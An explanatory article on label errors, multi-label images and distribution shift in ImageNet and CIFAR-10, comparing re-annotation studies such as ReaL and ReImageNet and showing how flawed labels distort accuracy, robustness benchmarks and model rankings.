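# Label ambiguity and distribution shift in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the limits they set on robustness research

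## The two datasets, their labels and what a robustness experiment measures

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that take the pixels of a picture and return the name of a class, such as "airplane" or "tabby cat". Both date from 2009. Each photograph has one recorded label, the class that scoring treats as correct. Accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Both datasets are also standard in research on robustness, which studies how well a classifier keeps working when its images change, whether by accident or because someone is trying to fool it.

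Most of these results rest on top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which a model's first guess equals the recorded label. For $N$ test images, where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its recorded label and $f(x_i)$ the model's first guess,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

and the bracket counts 1 when guess and label agree and 0 when they do not. The formula contains no term for what the photograph actually shows. If $y_i$ is a poor description of $x_i$, the mismatch enters the score as though it were a fact about the model.

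### How the images got their labels

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images that other researchers gathered by entering nouns from WordNet into search engines. WordNet is a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a hierarchy from broad terms to narrow ones.

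Every picture therefore started with a provisional label, the search term that had found it. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, who created the dataset, paid students to remove the mismatches. Each student took one class and checked all the pictures found under that word or a narrower one, such as "cargo ship" or "frigate" for "ship". The instruction sheet told students to ask themselves whether they would be quite likely to use the class name if they had to describe the main object with a single basic category. They had to reject any picture with two roughly equally prominent objects, and to treat a wrong inclusion as worse than a wrong exclusion. The creators then checked every label themselves.

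CIFAR-10 thus has one label per image because its makers tried to discard every picture that needed more than one. Its weakness is low resolution. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that it is as if people had labeled the images before they were shrunk, since the search term belongs to the full-size picture. A student who knows that a greenish blur came from a search for "frog" can reasonably accept that label, but a classifier, or a person who doesn't know the search term, may have less information to identify the image.

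ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10. The relevant version, ImageNet-1k, is the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. Its class list has not changed since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because the organisers kept the test labels secret, researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The team picked 1,000 classes from the WordNet hierarchy, none of them an ancestor of another. For each class they queried several image search engines with its synonyms, often adding a word from the parent class ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound"), and repeated the queries in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace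 for small paid tasks, then saw sets of candidate images with the class definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained such an object. The team encouraged them to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects in the scene. At least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each class, and the team used those votes to work out how much agreement the class required, with "Burmese cat" needing more voters than "cat".

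Marking every object from 1,000 classes in more than a million images was too expensive, so the team recorded one class per image. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where an algorithm cannot know which fruit to name. The competition therefore scored top-5 error, which counts a model as right if any of its five guesses matches the label, whereas top-1 accuracy considers only its first guess.

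Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. The search query had already fixed the label, and the workers could only confirm or reject it. This matters when interpreting the early quality checks. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images and found 5 errors, or 99.7 percent precision. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators and judged about 12 percent of its labels incorrect. The organisers had split a single pool of images at random into validation and test sets, so a difference in the photographs can hardly explain the gap. The standard of checking is a likelier explanation. Someone who sees a small spotted wild cat under the heading "tiger cat" may well agree, unless they know that the heading means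 a striped domestic cat. The 12 percent also depends partly on how Volkov and colleagues revised some class definitions.

### Three ways in which one label can fail

A more complete description of an image would give a probability for every class. This is usually written $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that the label is $y$ given the image $x$. One can think of it as how often each class would come up if the same image went through the labelling process many times. A sharp photograph of a frog might get "frog" every time, while a blurred animal might get "cat" in 60 percent of cases and "dog" in 40. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, state that a single label loses nothing only if $p(y \mid x)$ is zero for every class except the recorded one. ImageNet images break this condition in at least three ways.

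Some images have several correct labels. Volkov and colleagues show a validation image labeled "computer mouse" that also contains a desk, a computer keyboard, its space bar, a cellular telephone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes. Even if a person could identify every object with certainty, the probability would still spread over several classes, because the task allows only one label and eight are correct. The same group found more than one class in a third of the validation images.

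**The label is wrong.** Another image in the validation set is labeled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Careful people would give "pier" a probability near zero and would have little trouble agreeing on a replacement.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) discusses a photograph of a grey cat labelled "tiger cat". WordNet defines a tiger cat by its striped coat, and ImageNet has a separate class, "tabby", for cats with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black. The cat may well fit one class better than the other, but its coat is not visible clearly enough to tell which. The two definitions also overlap, which makes the choice harder.

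These problems need different fixes. For the crowded desk, researchers can accept any of the correct labels, which gives multi-label accuracy. For the bridge, they can replace the label. Neither fix helps with the grey cat, where the most faithful record is a soft label, which gives each class a probability estimated from many people's answers. Peterson and colleagues collected soft labels for the CIFAR-10 test images.

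### Bayes error

When $p(y \mid x)$ is spread over several classes, even a perfect classifier will sometimes disagree with the recorded label. The best it can do is to name the most probable class for each image, and it will then be wrong with probability one minus that class's share. Averaging this over all images gives the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can reach. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the general formula:

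$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1 - \max_c\, p(y = c \mid x)\,\right].$$

With two classes, the term inside the brackets is the smaller of the two probabilities. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses this to make a direct estimate by averaging the smaller probability across images.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pictures of cats and dogs. Everyone agrees on 90 of them, so the smaller of the two label probabilities is 0. For six others, 80 percent of people say one animal and 20 percent say the other, so the smaller probability is 0.2. People split evenly on the last four, so it is 0.5. The sum over all the pictures is $6 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3.2$, so the Bayes error is 3.2 percent. No classifier can have an expected top-1 accuracy above 96.8 percent on fresh labels drawn in the same way. Ishida and colleagues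 note that a model that beats this limit may have overfitted to its test set.

An estimate of the Bayes error depends on the labelling process as well as the images. If the people who supply the probabilities see only the shrunken images, while the recorded labels come from the full-size ones, the estimate will be too high, as Ushio and colleagues show on CIFAR-10. The Bayes error also differs from the share of wrong labels. Random mistakes raise it because no model can predict them, but systematic mistakes may not. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that photographs of tigers make up a significant part of ImageNet's "tiger cat" class in both the training and validation images, and a model that learns a pattern in these mistakes can be scored as correct for repeating them.

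### Two kinds of robustness experiment

One way to test robustness is to collect different images and measure accuracy again. This tests a model under distribution shift, a difference between the processes that produced two sets of images and labels. The shift can be large, as when drawings replace photographs, and it can be unintended. Kisel and colleagues report that the "canoe" class in ImageNet consists mainly of canoes in the training set but contains only kayaks in the validation set, even though the organisers used the same collection strategy for both.

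Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to keep the shift as small as possible. They built new test sets for both datasets by repeating the original procedures, including ImageNet-V2, a 10,000-image replication of the ImageNet validation set. Two of the authors took the part of the CIFAR-10 students, and Mechanical Turk workers again filtered the ImageNet candidates. In their notation, $\mathcal{D}$ is the original distribution, $\mathcal{D}'$ the new one, and $L$ a model's error rate. The distribution gap is

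$$L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right].$$

Both distributions are over image-label pairs, so a change in how people assign labels will change the gap, as will a change in the photographs.

The other kind of experiment deliberately alters the original test images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, within a fixed size limit, chosen to make a model err. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 for each pixel's red, green and blue intensities. Computers commonly store these intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 intensities by at most 8. For ImageNet, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a limit of 4/255.

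Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the contest between attacker and model as a single problem. For $N$ training images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $\delta_i$ for the perturbation of image $x_i$, $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ for the largest change it makes to any one intensity, and $\varepsilon$ for the limit on that change, such as 8/255. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model gives less probability to the label $y_i$. For every image, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and training looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the attacker calculates whether to increase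 or decrease each intensity to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats.

Robust accuracy is top-1 accuracy measured after such an attack on every test image. Ideally, an image would count only if the model classified it correctly under every permitted change, but nobody can check them all for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues instead run four attacks in turn, each on the images the model still classified correctly after the previous ones. A stronger attack might succeed where these failed, so the published figure is an upper bound on accuracy under all permitted changes.

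Both kinds of experiment assume that the recorded label is right before and after the change. With newly collected images, the new labels must be right as often as the old ones. A model that always names the object correctly would score 95 percent on an old set with 5 percent wrong labels and 91 percent on a new set with 9 percent wrong labels. A reader would probably conclude that the model had trouble with the new images.

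An adversarial test scores the original and the altered image against the same $y$. Croce and colleagues say that the usual limits on the alteration are meant to leave the true label unchanged. This seems safe for a clear photograph of a truck, but less so for a picture that 55 percent of people call a cat and 45 percent a dog, where even a slight change could alter which label the majority chooses. If the original label is wrong, as with the suspension bridge labelled "pier", a model that recognises the bridge fails, while one that answers "pier" before and after the attack counts as robust.

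How much the effects of labelling and collection matter depends on their size relative to the differences that robustness papers report, which are often small. In early 2021 the top three entries on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies of 66.56, 65.87 and 64.58 percent. On 10,000 test images, first and second place were 69 images apart. For comparison, 12 percent of ImageNet's validation set is about 6,000 images. Even a large number of bad labels won't change the ranking if they lower every model's accuracy by the same amount. But bad labels may be concentrated in the images that robustness researchers care about. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36 percent of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, have a wrong label.

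## How many ImageNet images have more than one correct label

Estimates of the share of ImageNet validation images with more than one correct label range from 11.0 to 33.3 percent across re-annotations. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so the teams all used image classifiers to suggest a short list of labels and asked people to judge the suggestions. They differed in which images they examined, whom they asked and what they treated as a separate label.

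### The re-annotations of 2020

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues set out to relabel the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They collected candidate labels from 19 classifiers, taking each one's top prediction for every image and any other class it scored unusually highly. This produced about 13 candidates per image, which was too many to check. To narrow these down, five computer vision experts labelled 256 images by hand, and the team looked for a small group of models whose candidates still covered nearly all of the experts' labels. Six models covered 97.1 percent of them, with 7.4 candidates per image.

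All six models agreed with the recorded label on about half of the images, and the team kept those labels without further checks. For each of the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers saw the picture next to up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each. Seeing "school bus" next to "passenger car" gave them a reason to reject "passenger car". The original workers lacked that reason because they judged one class at a time.

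The team combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates how often each worker errs. For animals it also counted the recorded label as a sixth vote, because crowd workers know little about species. The resulting set, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, for which no label had enough support.

ReaL accuracy is multi-label accuracy computed with these labels. The recorded labels score only 90.02 percent on it, and two models had already passed that, with 90.55 and 90.54 percent. Beyer and colleagues also found that an extra point of top-1 accuracy on the recorded labels went with about 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

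Tsipras and colleagues studied a smaller sample of 10,000 images, ten from each class, in more detail. They combined the top five predictions of ten models with the recorded label, which gave about 14 candidate labels per image. Crowd workers first judged each candidate in isolation, as in the original ImageNet task. For nearly 40 percent of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one. This also happened with images of a single object, for which workers sometimes accepted as many as ten classes. The original procedure was evidently poor at filtering out classes that look alike.

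A second group of workers then saw the best-supported candidate labels together, chose one for each distinct object, and named the main object. By majority vote, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contained objects from at least two classes. On 650 of those, most workers named a main object other than the one in the recorded label. Every model the team tested had a top-1 accuracy about ten percentage points lower on multi-object images than on the rest. The gap nearly disappeared when the team accepted the label of any object in the image.

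### Reviewing the mistakes of a strong model

By 2022 the best models scored above 95 percent on multi-label accuracy, and it was unclear how many of their remaining errors were real. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 validation images. Shankar and colleagues had already collected multiple labels for these images by having experts review the predictions of 70 models. ViT-3B had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 percent on ImageNet and a multi-label accuracy of 96.3 percent on this subset.

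A panel of five reviewers examined the mistakes, discussed every image on which they disagreed and then voted. Some cases took research. For example, ViT-3B had called one yellow car a taxi, although nothing else in the picture marked it as one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found photographs of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate design.

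The panel decided that 298 of the 676 mistakes, or 44 percent, were correct, unclear or made on images with a bad label, which raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy to 97.9 percent. About 40 percent of the 378 remaining mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Results were similar for a second model, where 92 of 198 previously unreviewed guesses were correct or concerned a problematic image.

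This suggests that any fixed list of valid labels goes out of date. People build the list from the predictions of existing models, so if a newer model is the first to identify an object, its prediction is not counted as correct. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the images on which a model and the existing labels disagreed, so they could not find a wrong label that the model repeated. ReaL misses the same kind of error wherever its six models agreed with the recorded label, as they may have done for some of the tigers labelled "tiger cat".

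### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues avoided this gap by annotating all 50,000 images from scratch, and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, who included dog and car enthusiasts but no wildlife experts. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that annotators had fewer to learn at a time. The median group had seven classes, and the largest, birds, had 59.

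Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its images, wrote a working definition of each class and settled doubtful cases with the authors. The definitions described what the images showed, even where this differed from WordNet's definition. WordNet defines the class "ear", for example, as a spike of grain, but nearly all the photographs in the class show corn. The team preferred to rename or redefine such a class rather than remove its images.

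The annotator then went through the images one by one. An object detector proposed five boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggested 20 classes, each illustrated with example photographs. The annotator could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and gave each object a box and one or more labels. The annotator could also mark an object as uncertain or record that the image contained nothing from the 1,000 classes.

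The labelling rules changed repeatedly during the work. At first, annotators had to label every visible object. They zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surrounding scene. The number of labels on an image depended on how hard its annotator had looked, so the team limited the task to objects that a person notices immediately.

Other questions came up only after the work had started, when annotators asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether an object seen only in a mirror counts as present. The team added tags for depictions and reflections, which let researchers analyse such objects separately. It also gave the same images to several annotators without telling them, and their disagreements revealed more cases that the instructions did not cover.

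Even trained annotators made many errors on hard images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who had relabelled 625 of the classes in an earlier stage of the project, compared their annotators' labels with those of GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. Where the two disagreed, they showed the annotators all the competing labels without naming their sources. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own in about half of these cases, and kept their original answer in the rest. The researchers concluded that people and language models label better together than either does alone. They began a second pass through all the images, using the final rules and language-model suggestions, but had not finished it when they published their results. They expected it to make only minor changes.

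ReImageNet assigns exactly one label to 31,448 images and several labels to 16,666, or 33.3 percent. The remaining 1,886 images, or 3.8 percent, contain no object from any ImageNet class. The recorded label is wrong on 2,763 of the single-label images and 1,387 of the multi-label ones. Adding the 1,886 images that no class fits gives 6,036 wrong labels, the 12 percent mentioned earlier. Nearly a third of these errors therefore can't be fixed by choosing a different ImageNet class.

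### How the new labels change accuracy

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels on the 48,114 images that have at least one valid class, treating synonymous classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equal. The last column below covers only the single-label images whose recorded label is wrong.

| Model | Type | Recorded labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) | New labels, where the recorded label is wrong (%) |
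|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 | 45.71 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48 | 74.87 | +5.39 | 45.93 |
| SigLIP | image-text matching | 84.87 | 87.86 | +2.99 | 43.68 |
| SigLIP2 | image-text matching | 85.82 | 88.43 | +2.61 | 42.96 |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text matching | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 | 42.60 |
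| DINOv3 | uses ImageNet training labels | 86.49 | 87.69 | +1.20 | 35.87 |
| EfficientNetV2 | uses ImageNet training labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 | 36.74 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | uses ImageNet training labels | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 | 36.30 |
| EVA-02 | uses ImageNet training labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 | 35.58 |

The gain is largest for the multimodal language models, which answer in free text that the team matches to the nearest class name. It is smallest for models that learn from ImageNet's training labels. EVA-02 is still the most accurate model overall, but on images with a wrong recorded label GPT-5.4 beats it by more than ten points.

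Language-model suggestions may nudge annotators towards labels that such models tend to choose, as the authors acknowledge, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gain. GPT-4o had already gained 6.0 points on the labels for 625 classes, which predate the second pass.

The new labels changed which of EVA-02's predictions counted as correct, even though its accuracy barely changed. On the 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues found that it scored 90.13 percent with the old labels and 90.04 percent with the new ones, but only 84.37 percent of images counted as correct under both. EVA-02 therefore predicted the recorded label on about 1,800 images where the annotators rejected that label. The annotators rejected the recorded label and found a valid one on 2,972 images, so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on about 60 percent of them. The same calculation gives 38 percent for GPT-4o. Some of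 these matches must be natural confusions between similar classes, or errors by the annotators, but EVA-02's higher figure suggests that it also learned mistakes that the training and validation labels share.

### Why the estimates run from 11.0 to 33.3 percent

The lowest figure comes from a study of label errors by Northcutt and colleagues, who had crowd workers review images that an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues list this study alongside three other re-annotations and their own.

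| Team | Images in the count | Images with several labels | Share | How the team arrived at several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% | crowd workers accepted another label as well as the recorded one |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% | crowd workers accepted several proposals, including synonyms |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% | experts accepted guesses from many models |
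| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% | crowd workers saw several distinct objects |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% | trained annotators labelled every object noticed at once |

The 11.0 percent applies only to the reviewed images. An algorithm selected them because their labels looked suspicious, so they are not representative of the whole validation set.

The share of ReaL images with several labels also depends on the denominator. Beyer and colleagues report that about 29 percent of the images they re-annotated have several labels. The figure falls to 14.9 percent of the full set because they gave a single label to every image on which the six models agreed. The lower figure is probably too low, because agreement on a first guess is weak evidence that nothing else is in the picture. All six models can predict "ox" for an image that also shows a barn.

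The teams also differed on when two labels count as distinct. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object, so a portable computer that fits both "laptop" and "notebook" counted once. In ReaL, the same computer can have both labels. ReImageNet merges such synonyms but automatically adds broader classes, so every image labeled "agaric" is also labeled "mushroom" and becomes multi-label. Tsipras and colleagues counted a car and its wheel separately, as did Volkov and colleagues.

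Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from how thoroughly annotators looked for objects. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure of 33.3 percent to having first asked for every visible object. The figure therefore includes some objects that a casual viewer would miss, and it may fall as the second pass applies the later rule. The choice of classes also matters. The earlier relabelling of 625 classes found more than one label on 37.9 percent of images, but it left out most wild animals, whose photographs less often contain a second ImageNet object.

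These choices affect reported scores so much that two multi-label accuracies are comparable only if they use the same label set. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02 on the 20,000 images that Shankar and colleagues had annotated, and it scored 96.34 percent with the older labels and 91.18 percent with ReImageNet's. On the sample from Tsipras and colleagues, it scored lower with the older labels (84.70 percent) than with ReImageNet's (91.01 percent). The crowd workers in the Tsipras study had to choose one label per object and often could not tell similar breeds apart, so a model that named the correct terrier breed could still be marked wrong.

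In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues compared the labels of four earlier studies image by image. Of the validation images, 57.2 percent had been reviewed in more than one study, but only 33 percent of the full set had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. The recorded label was correct for nearly 94 percent of the images on which the studies agreed. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in a large minority of difficult images.

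### Where the extra labels come from

Many pictures contain several objects. The ImageNet team chose classes that are distinct as concepts, but objects from some of these classes often appear together. Anemone fish live among sea anemones, and microphones stand on stages. In ReaL, 87 percent of the images with a desktop computer also have a monitor.

Even a single object can have several correct labels when class definitions overlap. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes, in 48 groups, whose members overlap or regularly appear together. For example, most African elephants are also "tuskers", meaning animals with tusks, and a space bar is part of a computer keyboard. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which have their own class.

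Synonyms can make a model look much worse than it is. OpenCLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified 35.8 percent of the training images labelled "laptop" as laptops and 44.6 percent as notebooks, so most of its answers for the class counted as errors. Across the validation set, its accuracy was 73.47 percent on the 151 problematic classes and 86.59 percent on the others.

Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, under a different label, so a model that memorised the training labels perfectly would get all 797 wrong. ImageNet's collectors had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes.

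Other images do not contain enough information to decide which label is correct. Volkov and colleagues give the example of two photographs of white cream on skin. A festival in the background of one suggests body paint, and a beach in the other suggests sunscreen. Either substance could appear in either place. An expert who relabelled the "mink" class for Kisel and colleagues judged 30 percent of its validation images ambiguous because the animal was too far away, blurred or partly hidden.

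Wild animals are also hard to label, because even a clear image may need a specialist to identify the species. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 experts to check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 wild-animal classes. The experts found that 12.3 percent of the images had a wrong label, ranging from 7 percent for birds to 27 percent for reptiles. They considered 11.9 percent of the classes to overlap with another class and 11.5 percent to be unclearly defined. Only 4.5 percent of the images contained more than one kind of animal, so wrong labels were more common in these classes than images with several kinds of animal.

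The worst case was the black-footed ferret, an endangered and nocturnal animal. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 98 percent of the images in this class were mislabeled, and nearly all of these showed domestic ferrets indoors. ImageNet has no class for domestic ferrets. The expert working with Kisel and colleagues likewise found that only one of 50 black-footed ferret images was correct, and confirmed only 44 percent of the "weasel" labels and 32 percent of the "polecat" labels.

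Asking more crowd workers would not remove errors of this kind. Majority voting helps when people make different mistakes, but most people will mistake a domestic ferret for its rare relative. The same problem limits ReImageNet, whose annotators used online guides to identify species. Its figure of 12 percent wrong labels is probably least reliable for wild animals, which make up 27 percent of the classes.

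### What a model would score by choosing among valid labels at random

Suppose a model recognises everything in a picture but has no way to tell which of the valid labels the dataset recorded. It picks one of them with equal probability. If an image has $k$ valid labels and the recorded label is among them, the model matches it with probability $1/k$. Let $a$ be the share of images with more than one valid label. The model is always right on the remaining $1-a$, so

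$$\text{expected top-1 accuracy} = (1-a) + a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\right] = 1 - a\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\right]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[1/k]$ is the average of $1/k$ over the multi-label images.

For example, if $a = 0.182$, close to the share in Shankar and colleagues' annotations, the multi-label images might have an average of 2.3 labels each. If 70 percent of them have two labels and 30 percent have three, then $\mathbb{E}[1/k] = 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.45$. The expected accuracy is then $1 - 0.182 \times 0.55$, or about 90 percent, so a model could lose ten percentage points without misidentifying anything.

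ReImageNet's counts imply a much larger loss. Of its multi-label images, 8,463 have two labels, 4,082 have three, 2,103 have four, 1,048 have five and 970 have six or more, so $\mathbb{E}[1/k]$ is about 0.39 and the expected accuracy is about 80 percent. The formula still assumes that the recorded label is always valid. If images with wrong recorded labels also count as errors, the model's expected accuracy falls to about 72 percent on the images that have a valid class.

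EVA-02 scores 91.33 percent on those same images. It can exceed the formula's value because that value is an upper limit, equal to one minus the Bayes error, only if the recorded label is an unpredictable draw from the valid ones. If the recorded label follows a pattern, a model can learn the pattern and do better.

The accuracies in the table imply that EVA-02's first guess was the recorded label or a synonym on at least 78 percent of the multi-label images whose recorded label is valid. Random choice among the valid labels would achieve about 39 percent. EVA-02 matched the recorded label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images. At most 27,800 of these can be single-label images with a correct recorded label, because it classified only that many such images correctly. Even if it also matched the recorded label on all 4,150 images where that label is wrong, about 12,000 matches must come from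 the 15,279 multi-label images with a valid recorded label.

Part of the pattern is reasonable, because the recorded label often names the most prominent object. On roughly 70 percent of the multi-object images in the sample from Tsipras and colleagues, no majority of annotators chose a different main object. A model that names the most prominent object will therefore beat random choice, even if it has learned nothing about how the dataset was made.

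On the other 30 percent, most people chose a main object other than the labeled one, so prominence cannot explain why models still matched the label far more often than random choice would. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of photographs of soldiers in a pickelhaube, a spiked Prussian helmet. People say the main object is the military uniform, but the recorded label is "pickelhaube". A search for "pickelhaube" returns many pictures of uniforms, whereas a search for "military uniform" rarely returns a pickelhaube. When an image shows both, the search term was probably "pickelhaube", and a model can learn to predict that label.

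Beyer and colleagues tested for such habits by comparing real models with a simulated one that picks at random from the ReaL labels. They used 253 classes where the simulated model scored below 90 percent, leaving out animal species that are hard to tell apart. On images labelled "desktop computer", the simulated model scored 29.9 percent and Noisy Student scored 71.1 percent. One class is weak evidence, because a model that always preferred "desktop computer" to "monitor" would gain on one class and lose on the other. But the best models beat random choice across the whole range of class accuracies, which such a fixed preference would not produce.

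*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, a much larger comparison by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, supports this. It analysed 962 models and found that missing labels explained up to 60 percent of a model's top-1 errors. As top-1 accuracy increased, the number of these errors first rose and then fell. The paper attributes the rise to models recognising more objects correctly, and the fall to models learning which of the correct labels the dataset tends to record.

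This second kind of learning is useful only if new images come from a similar process. If researchers build a test set with different search terms, a model may match fewer recorded labels even though it recognises the objects just as well, and the drop in accuracy would look like a failure of robustness.

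## Whether wrong labels change which model ranks higher

When a test image has a wrong label, a model that predicts that label is scored as correct. A model that matches many wrong labels can therefore rank above one that recognises more objects.

### How the less accurate model can win

Suppose that 6 percent of the images in a test set have a wrong label. Model A is right on 96 percent of the correctly labelled images, and model B on 95 percent. On the mislabelled images, A's guess matches the wrong label 20 percent of the time and B's 50 percent. Their top-1 accuracies are

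$$\text{A: } 0.94 \times 0.96 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 91.4\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.94 \times 0.95 + 0.06 \times 0.50 = 92.3\%.$$

Model A gains 0.94 points over model B from the correctly labelled images, but B gains 1.8 points over A from the mislabelled ones, so B ranks higher overall.

More generally, let $m$ be the share of wrong labels, $c$ a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled images and $r$ the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Its expected top-1 accuracy is $(1-m)c + mr$, so B overtakes A when

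$$m\,(r_B - r_A) > (1-m)\,(c_A - c_B).$$

In the example, this happens once $m$ exceeds 3.2 percent. If the wrong labels were random draws from 1,000 classes, both values of $r$ would be close to zero and A would stay ahead.

A larger test set would not help if its images came from the same process, because they would have wrong labels at the same rate. The measured accuracies would settle at 91.4 percent for A and 92.3 percent for B, which is the wrong order. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 images it is about 0.9 points for each model, so A could still come out ahead by luck. With a million images it is about 0.03 points, and B would almost certainly come out ahead. A confidence interval based on the number of images does not account for this bias, since it covers only sampling error.

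### Confident learning

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*) looked in practice for such reversals in model rankings. They searched ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet's validation set, for wrong labels. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they first narrowed the search with confident learning. This method, from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019, *Confident Learning*), uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that may be wrong.

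The classifier first gives every image a probability for each class. It must not have been trained on that image's label, because it could have memorized the label. For ImageNet, the team used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained only on the training set.

The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives to the class on images with that recorded label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for "cat", 0.60 for "dog" and 0.90 for "frog", and the classifier gives an image labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.25 for "cat", 0.65 for "dog" and 0.10 for "frog". Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method counts the image as a probable dog with the label "cat". If several classes reach their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one, and if none does, it leaves the image out of the count. Separate thresholds correct for a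 classifier that is generally more confident about some classes than others.

With 100 images per label, the counts might look like this:

| Recorded label | Probably a cat | Probably a dog | Probably a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 72 | 6 | 2 |
| dog | 8 | 72 | 0 |
| frog | 0 | 4 | 76 |

Each row accounts for only 80 of its 100 images, so the method scales the counts up by 100/80. This turns the 20 images off the diagonal into an estimated 25 label errors among 300 images. For each image, the method then takes the probability of the recorded label, subtracts the highest probability of any other class, and flags the 25 images with the lowest results.

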